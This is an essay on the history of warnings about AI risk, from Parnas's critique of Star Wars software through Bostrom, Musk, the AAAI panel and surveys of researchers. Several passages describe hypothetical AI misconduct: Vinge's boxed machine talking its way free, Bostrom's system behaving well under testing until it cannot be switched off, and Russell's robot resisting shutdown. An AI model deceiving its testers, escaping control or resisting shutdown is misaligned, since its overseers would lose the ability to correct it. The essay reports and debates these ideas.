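This resembles Wiener's 1960 warning about a missile-firing machine trained on war games. Its programmers forgot to include the protection of cities, much as NORAD's forgot to account for the moon. CPSR gave an annual award in Wiener's name. But the computers Borning described were dangerous because they lacked common sense, not because they were becoming cleverer than people, and he concluded that the threat of nuclear war was a political problem that needed political solutions.

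### Parnas and Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was supposed to detect Soviet missiles and shoot them down, partly from space. Computers would have to control it, because the first chance to hit a missile would last only about ninety seconds after its launch was detected.

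Parnas sat on the panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the programme's software. He stressed that he had no political objection to weapons. He had long advised the military and had spent more than eight years working on software for its aircraft.

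He began with the difference between software and other kinds of engineering. For most traditional products, a small change in conditions produces a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test a few cases and rely on mathematics for those in between. But a program can be in an enormous number of states, and it may behave quite differently in an untested state than in similar states that were tested. Programmers still produce working software because they test it under realistic conditions, correct the errors and test it again.

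None of this would be possible with missile defence. The programmers would not know in advance what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the whole system without a nuclear war, and the war would end before anyone could correct a mistake. "I am not a modest man," Parnas wrote, but he said he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect twenty more years of research to change this.

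He also rejected the two remedies most often suggested, mathematical proofs of correctness and AI. The programs that researchers had proved correct were all well under 500 lines long, while an official study estimated that missile defence would need six to ten million. Proof methods could improve, but they would still need a correct specification. He distrusted the rule-based AI programs of the time because researchers built them by adding a new rule whenever the old ones failed, until nobody could predict what the program would do. The rules usually came from human experts, and he doubted that anyone was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

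Another group of government advisers recommended dividing the system into battle stations that would need less coordination. Borning thought the stations would still interact in ways nobody could test. Parnas's argument is weaker against a defence designed to stop only some of the missiles, because such a defence would not have to work perfectly the first time. But Reagan had promised to make the missiles obsolete, and Borning pointed out that it would be unwise to give up deterrence for a defence nobody could trust.

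In his later column, Parnas still thought the real risk of AI was that people would depend on untrustworthy programs, especially ones that almost always worked. He also wrote that neural networks could do nothing that conventional computers could not, and that conventional programs were generally more efficient. The spread of neural networks has made that judgement outdated, but it has also made his worry about trust more pressing, because even a network's designers often cannot explain a particular answer.

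### Harms already happening

Terry Winograd, who wrote a famous early language program at MIT and later turned away from AI, expressed a similar view in The Outline's interview *Is artificial intelligence going off the rails?*. He placed Elon Musk's warnings towards the "clickbait" end of the debate. Winograd believed AI was contributing to huge problems because it would change employment and take human consideration out of decisions, not because it would become as clever as a person. He still thought it was good to discuss the larger questions if people could do so without hysteria.

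Other critics have gone further and called talk of extinction a distraction. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. Like Weizenbaum, they held the people who built and used the systems responsible, and they thought stories about all-powerful machines helped companies avoid that responsibility.

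But both dangers can be real. A biased hiring program today is no evidence that a more capable system will be safe in ten years. Some remedies also address both dangers, including independent testing, accident reporting and legal liability for developers. The charge of distraction therefore holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle whether legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem when they take up the other. Some policies may also reduce one danger while worsening the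 other. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might make a disaster less likely, but it would add to the concentration of power that the critics fear.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for a middle course between preparing for a superintelligence that remakes society and leaving things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. They want to reform institutions and make society better able to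 withstand shocks, which they consider the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

Their argument is strongest against gradual harms, because institutions have time to respond. It is weaker if a system can do something irreversible before anyone reacts, as Wiener feared. Much therefore depends on which decisions people let machines make quickly and on their own.

### Who decides to launch

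Governments have come closest to accepting Weizenbaum's rule for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, later said AI "should not be in the loop" when leaders made such decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Neither is a treaty or gives other countries a way to check that the promise is being kept.

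A person can also base the final decision on a computer's mistake. For this reason, the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, along with any other technology that engineers cannot guarantee to be reliable. In June 1980, officers in Nebraska who doubted their screen could telephone NORAD, where the staff knew what the satellites and radars had detected. If an AI system had produced the warning, the staff at NORAD might not have known why either.

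## Public warnings and the field's rejection of them, 1988 to 2016

Parnas and Borning worried that computers were not intelligent enough to trust. In the same years Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to become more intelligent than people and replace them, and he looked forward to it. Over the next 25 years, this idea spread from a few researchers to writers, businessmen and famous scientists, but many of the best-known people in AI rejected it.

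### Moravec and Vinge

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a future in which humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He reasoned that people already kept much of their culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, that culture could keep developing without people. He did not regard this as oblivion, partly because he hoped people could transfer their minds into computers.

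In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) found Moravec's book thought-provoking on every page but faulted him for neglecting the "darker psychological and moral implications" of what he imagined. Leithauser suggested that people might make themselves extinct on the day they made themselves immortal in the way Moravec described. He also guessed that most experts would agree with Moravec that the human mind was a kind of machine.

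The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented much the same expectation as a danger. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so that forecast has not yet failed.

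Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his argument, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also considered two ways of keeping such a machine safe. The first was to lock it up and use only its answers. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Given some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The second way was to build strict rules into the machine. He expected the rules to make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

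Vinge's comparison with rabbits is weak, because rabbits did not design people. His analogy of a prisoner in a house assumes a desire to escape, and he gave no reason why a machine would have one. His argument about competition does not depend on that assumption, and he also used it against prohibition. He argued that even if every government feared the result, a ban would only ensure that somebody else built such a machine first.

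Vinge also described a workshop on building a thinking machine, held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that a mind did not need a biological brain, and they disagreed mainly about the hardware. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that the brain was as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the time.

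### Joy's comparison with 1945

In April 2000, Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) described how a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had persuaded him that intelligent robots might be close. He was alarmed by genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics together.

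Joy argued that with the new technologies, individuals or small groups could cause a disaster using knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which had required closely guarded information and rare raw materials that were effectively unavailable to anyone but a country seeking a bomb. Biological and chemical weapons had also tended to need large programmes.

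Joy added that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines might be able to copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". He also thought they would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, and concluded that the situation in 1945 had been "simpler than the one we now face". Governments then could develop nuclear weapons in secret national laboratories, keep military work reasonably separate from civilian work, and detect other countries' tests by their radioactivity. By contrast, companies were developing the new technologies for profit, with no clear line between peaceful and military uses.

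This comes closer to ranking the dangers than anything the nine pioneers are reliably known to have said before 1980. But Joy was comparing how hard the dangers would be to control, and he was not writing about AI alone. His most vivid disasters were an engineered plague and self-copying nanomachines that destroyed all life, neither of which requires AI. For robots, his claim that knowledge would be enough depended on a forecast that computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 would be on sale by 2030. Fredkin had made a similar assumption when he imagined a paper boy saving up for the equipment.

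Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. He admitted that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. The precedent is also less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

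Several people had already told Joy that he was worrying too much. Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgement he trusted, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Others told him that experts had written about these dangers before. Joy replied that knowing about a danger was no reason to do nothing about it.

The fullest reply came within weeks from John Seely Brown, the director of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) pointed out that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, which never happened because protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had slowed the industry "to a crawl". They noted that protests and boycotts had also checked the seemingly unstoppable spread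 of genetically modified crops within the previous year. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for leaving out such forces.

They thought worries about robots in particular were premature, because robots could not learn "in any significant way" and computer science was about as far as ever from matching the common sense of a five-year-old. They said futurists tended to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", taking one step and assuming the rest would be easy.

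Their history is good evidence that people can restrain a technology. But two of the forces on their list were the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, who objected after those reactors had failed. Society can learn from an accident only if it survives, and Joy feared accidents that nobody would survive. A power station is also much easier to find and inspect than a piece of knowledge. Their reassurance about learning no longer holds, because machines have since become very good at it.

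Brown and Duguid ended more generously, comparing Joy to Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose gloomy predictions had alerted people to dangers and so helped to prevent them.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and he chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI, the panel was to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety. The members were leading AI researchers, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni and David McAllester. After several months of email and telephone calls, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

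In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They wrote that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers focused on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer-term problems.

The panel still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to reduce surprises. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. The panel also recommended telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

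These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers had not yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to study its likelihood, they were in a poor position to tell the public that the likelihood was low. The interim report also barely explained why they were comfortable, apart from remarking that AI scientists found progress "somewhat disappointing". That was a fair description of the previous two decades, but it is little evidence of what would happen if progress sped up.

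Not every member shared the scepticism. McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term control, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves one day, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The blogger Scott Alexander reported McAllester's views in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), which collected what prominent researchers had said on the subject.

Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safeguards for genetic engineering, soon after the pause that Michie admired. Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because of that meeting, but mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place". They stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem in the middle of a moratorium, while AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, and they therefore recommended no pause.

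The panel did better on nearer dangers. Its members foresaw malicious software that could learn about its victims, unclear legal liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems, and machines that expressed feelings they did not have. They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning.

The panel had a more lasting result than Michie's meeting. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a new Stanford University project to the panel. The project was to assess the effects of AI every few years for a century. Its first report, in 2016, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Few of the people giving warnings had said the threat was imminent, so the report did not contradict most of them.

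### Bostrom and the bomb

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. He also argued that machines with very different goals would seek the same few things as means to those goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In his best-known example, a machine built to make paperclips takes over the world because everything in it, including people, could be used to make more.

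He thought testing might not reveal the problem, because a machine that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer switch it off, and only then pursue its real goal.

*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that he sometimes compared people with gorillas, since both are primates but one dominates the planet and the other is close to extinction. It also quotes the most famous sentence from his book *Superintelligence*, which says that before an intelligence explosion "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". Bostrom wrote that a sensible child would put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and call an adult, but that there were many children, each with a trigger, and no adult to call. Chace's *Book review superintelligence* described the passage as a powerful rallying cry.

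Bostrom used the bomb as an analogy to describe how immature people were compared with the power of what they were handling. He did not say in this passage that AI was worse than nuclear weapons.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepted that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence friendly, but thought it rational to assume that somebody would find out. Agar's *Don't worry about superintelligence* distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot, and puts this one in the first group. He concluded that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI. Researchers do solve many such problems, usually after several failures, but Bostrom argued that the first serious failure with a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. Agar's optimism also depends on enough people working on the problem in time.

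### "Potentially more dangerous than nukes"

On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) printed this post and a second one, in which Musk hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a larger one.

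Musk's post is the first explicit and well-documented statement in this section that ranks AI above nuclear weapons in danger. The comparison was his own, but he qualified it with "potentially" and gave no argument beyond recommending a book. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, published within days of the post, noted that people had shared or favourited it thousands of times.

Musk repeated the idea in stronger terms. That October he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that "we are summoning the demon", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, he dropped the word "potentially" and said that "AI is far more dangerous than nukes." According to Eurasia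 Review's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, he drew the comparison to point out that nobody would let people build nuclear warheads whenever they liked.

In the same talk Musk limited the claim to digital superintelligence. He said narrow AI, which does one kind of job, would put people out of work and produce better weapons but was "not a species-level risk". A few weeks earlier the psychologist Steven Pinker had suggested that if Musk really feared AI he would stop building self-driving cars. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) quotes Musk's reply that Pinker had confused a car's AI with general AI, which would have a million times more computing power and an "open-ended" goal. Musk was right that these were different things. The distinction also means he was comparing existing weapons with machines that did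 not exist, and he did not estimate how likely either was to cause a catastrophe.

The phrase returned in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of more powerful systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both supported the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). A few days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI had left the industry, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

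Musk then replied to his own 2014 post with "Twelve years ago". *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes the original post correctly, but a headline on the same page reports that he warned twelve years earlier that AI *is* more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In Colombia, Semana also covered the reply in *Elon Musk vuelve a alertar sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026). The reply proved that Musk had given the warning early, but that has no bearing on whether the warning is correct.

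### Hawking's warning

The physicist Stephen Hawking may have reached an even wider public. In May 2014, he and three co-authors wrote in the British newspaper *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. That December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and people could not compete because biological evolution is so slow.

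Hawking's argument adds Darwinian competition to Good's intelligence explosion. It depends on the assumption that the machine would compete with people, which he did not explain. In that remark he warned of extinction but did not compare AI with nuclear weapons.

Journalists objected that neither Hawking nor Musk worked on AI. Alexander quotes a *Popular Science* article claiming that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence now or in the future. But one of Hawking's three co-authors was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had co-written the field's standard textbook.

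### Ng, Brooks and LeCun

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and might then be dying from overcrowding and pollution there, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet because nobody had landed on the planet. Ng also thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from the loss of jobs, which he considered a real coming problem.

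In 1972 McCarthy argued for delaying policy, and Ng's joke extends that argument to safety research. The argument is good if the danger is centuries away and early work would be useless. Russell disputed the first condition with an example from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and less than twenty-four hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an expert's confidence is a poor guarantee of a long delay, though it doesn't prove Ng wrong, since experts have also dismissed many things that never happened. Russell later adapted the Mars comparison, saying that AI researchers were like people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

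The American government's position was closer to Ng's. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report of October 2016, accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but said that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by MIRI, a research institute that studies the danger, reproduces the passage. According to the report, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems. That is sensible if later problems resemble present ones, but a machine that behaves well only until it can no longer be stopped would be a new kind of problem.

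Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* (2014) that people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with progress towards a machine that had intentions of its own. The programs of 2014 could label a photograph of a cat but did not know what a cat was or want anything from it. He wrote that if researchers were very lucky, in thirty years they might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard, which would make robots more useful tools. He thought it was a mistake to worry that anyone would develop malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

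Brooks knew better than most people how hard it was to make a robot cope with an ordinary room, and he was right that skill at one task does not bring understanding of everything else. But his forecast looks far too cautious now that AI systems can converse, write software and carry out long tasks by themselves. The careful versions of the warning also never involved malevolence. In a passage Alexander quotes, Russell worried about badly chosen values combined with "increasingly capable decision-making systems". Wiener described a missile machine that destroyed the country even though it had no more intentions than Brooks's lizard.

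Whether AI is a tool also depends on how people choose to build it. A program that only answers questions is a tool in the ordinary sense, but one that is told to make money and given a bank account and an internet connection decides for itself what to do next. Companies have a strong reason to build the second kind because it saves more work, as one would expect from Vinge's argument about competition.

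Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected to the idea that an intelligent machine would want power. In written answers to the public in 2016, he argued that people become violent when threatened, grow jealous and fight over resources because evolution built these habits into them for survival. Machines did not evolve that way, he argued, so they would have these habits only if somebody built them in, and he saw no reason why anybody would. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador later wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

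LeCun's argument works well against Turing's prediction that machines would take control, and against Hawking's talk of competition. The usual reply is that a machine may seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Alexander cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced systems with very different purposes would tend towards some of the same dangerous aims. Russell gave the example of a robot that resists being switched off so it can finish fetching coffee.

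Bostrom's gorilla example illustrates both sides. LeCun could point out that people evolved to want land and food, and that a machine would not have evolved such wants. But hardly anybody wished to dominate gorillas. People have brought them close to extinction mostly by clearing forests and hunting, because they wanted things that conflicted with the gorillas' survival. Whether a machine would want things that conflict with human survival depends on its goals and how far it pursues them, which LeCun thought designers could control.

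He also argued that if somebody did build a dangerous machine, others could build a more specialised one solely to destroy it. With equal computing power, he said, the specialised machine would win, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent human. This could work against a machine that people noticed early, but it would help less if the machine had concealed its aims or already had more computers than its opponent.

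Russell reported that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue seriously. Like Fredkin's account of his colleagues, this is one worried man's report of conversations with people he did not name. Alexander supported Russell's claim with a list of well-known researchers who had said similar things openly, among them Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a leading expert on machines that learn by trial and error. Alexander chose people who had expressed such views, so his list shows that the field was divided but not how evenly. Measuring that requires polls, such as those of 2016.

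Alexander also thought the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and he and the most prominent people worried about AI agreed with both points. The two sides still disagreed about whether to start work on safety before anyone knew how to build human-level AI.

### The 2015 open letter

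The Future of Life Institute tried to get the two sides to agree on that question. According to the NZ Herald, 33 people met in 2014 at the home of the MIT physicist Max Tegmark to discuss threats from technology, and decided to found the institute. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, it published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI.

The signatories wrote that AI was making steady progress and that its effects on society would probably grow. They thought the possible benefits were huge, including an end to disease and poverty, and recommended more research on how to get those benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," they wrote. A longer document accompanying the letter listed research topics, including the effects of AI on employment, the law on self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, and ways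 to verify that a program behaves as intended.

Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Russell and LeCun signed, as did DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Horvitz and Selman also signed, six years after their panel had recorded its scepticism.

The letter did not mention superintelligence, extinction or nuclear weapons, give dates or probabilities, or propose that anyone stop or slow down. The accompanying document discussed an intelligence explosion and loss of control, but only as subjects worth investigating, and it quoted both the AAAI panel's doubts and the panel's call for research. People could sign the letter whether they expected machines to wipe out humanity or thought the idea absurd but wanted more reliable software. The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers supported work on safety, but not that they believed Musk's comparison.

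## What AI researchers believed when asked

Surveys give a better picture of how opinion in the field was divided than open letters or lists of quotations do. In the longest-running series, from 2016 to 2023, the median researcher consistently put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. Over the same years, researchers came to expect highly capable machines sooner, and many more of them wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

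### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, polled the society's fellows, senior researchers honoured for their work. His only question was when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive.

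Etzioni published the results under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reached that conclusion by arguing that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked about dates in his poll, not danger. They wrote that Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the field's best-known worriers as evidence that experts were not worried. They added that by the same reasoning people should ignore climate change.

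Dafoe and Russell preferred a poll that Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. One of its four groups was the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence about danger because respondents were asked about it directly. But the figure combines merely bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it does not show how many people feared catastrophe.

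In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he and his critics still differed on many details. His poll cannot support the headline, but it is relevant to how urgent the problem seemed. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is fifty years off has more reason to wait, as McCarthy did in 1972, and the quarter of respondents who said "never" presumably did not fear it at all.

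### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the only series of surveys that asked researchers nearly the same questions several times. She wrote to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 survey, which had 352 replies, a response rate of about 21%. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023, it expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and 2,778 people replied (15%).

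For the main question about danger, respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then gave probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The median probability that respondents gave the worst outcome was 5% in all three surveys. In 2022 the mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

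Not many respondents gave an answer near the 5% median. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that a quarter of that year's respondents answered 0%. Nearly half answered 10% or more, so that leaves only about a quarter in between.

In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It gave each respondent one of two versions, or one of three in 2023, chosen at random. The 2023 answers were as follows:

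| What might cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%.

The survey results show no clear trend. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean probability respondents gave such an outcome then fell in 2023. But when AI Impacts asked the same direct questions about extinction in 2022 and 2023, the answers barely changed.

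Other opinions changed much more. In 2016 the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 forecast and 2047 in the 2023 forecast. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI and 12% wanted less, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). By 2023, 70% wanted more.

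In all three surveys, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, whereas the AAAI panel had recorded overall scepticism in 2009. Of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, the median respondent thought only one, taking "actions to attain power", was less likely than not.

In 2023, 54% of the AI researchers surveyed said the problem of machines doing what people ask for rather than what they want was very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other AI problems. Many evidently accepted that the problem was important but thought, like McCarthy, that it could wait.

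In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that 68% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### "At least as bad as an all-out nuclear war"

The survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, to compare AI with nuclear war. It ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

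Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that the decisions of AI systems could plausibly lead to a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The rest disagreed or weakly disagreed, and the survey had no neutral option.

The statement was about whether a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was, so a person who put the chance at 1% could reasonably agree with it, and so could someone who put it at 50%. It did not mention extinction or machines taking control. The AI decisions it referred to could include a warning computer starting a nuclear war by mistake, the danger that Borning described in 1987. The statement likened an AI disaster to a nuclear one only in the scale of harm. Respondents were not asked whether AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which would also require comparing how likely the two disasters are.

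Press reports often shortened the result to a third of AI researchers saying that AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Michael and colleagues used that phrase as a label in their paper, but the respondents never saw it. The respondents were also specialists in one branch of AI. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published enough to count, about 5% of the 6,323 who were eligible, so the 36% represents roughly a hundred people.

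The respondents were not a random sample. Americans made up 58% of them but only 35% of the members of the field's main society, and 37% of respondents heard about the survey through Twitter. Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree.

Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. That is fair if "harm" includes smaller disasters, but not if it means only catastrophes on the scale of nuclear war. Other respondents objected to the word "decisions", arguing that every decision an AI system makes can be traced to the people who chose its data, design and use. Samuel had made much the same point to Wiener in 1960.

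About 23% of respondents thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that future NLP research would do the world more good than harm.

### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

On first reading, the largest survey of AI researchers so far suggests less concern about existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, called the results a corrective to media hype.

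The result is consistent with the 5% median, because the question measures what comes to mind first. A person can think that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster and still worry most about fake news. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, and "disempowerment" had another 1.0%. The three total at most 8.4%, since some answers may fall into more than one. The result is still good evidence that few researchers regard extinction as the main problem with AI. Only 9% thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

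O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise other recent surveys. In one of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In another, 76% of 475 AAAI members thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI as general as human intelligence. The second result concerns the methods of the time and is weak evidence about danger.

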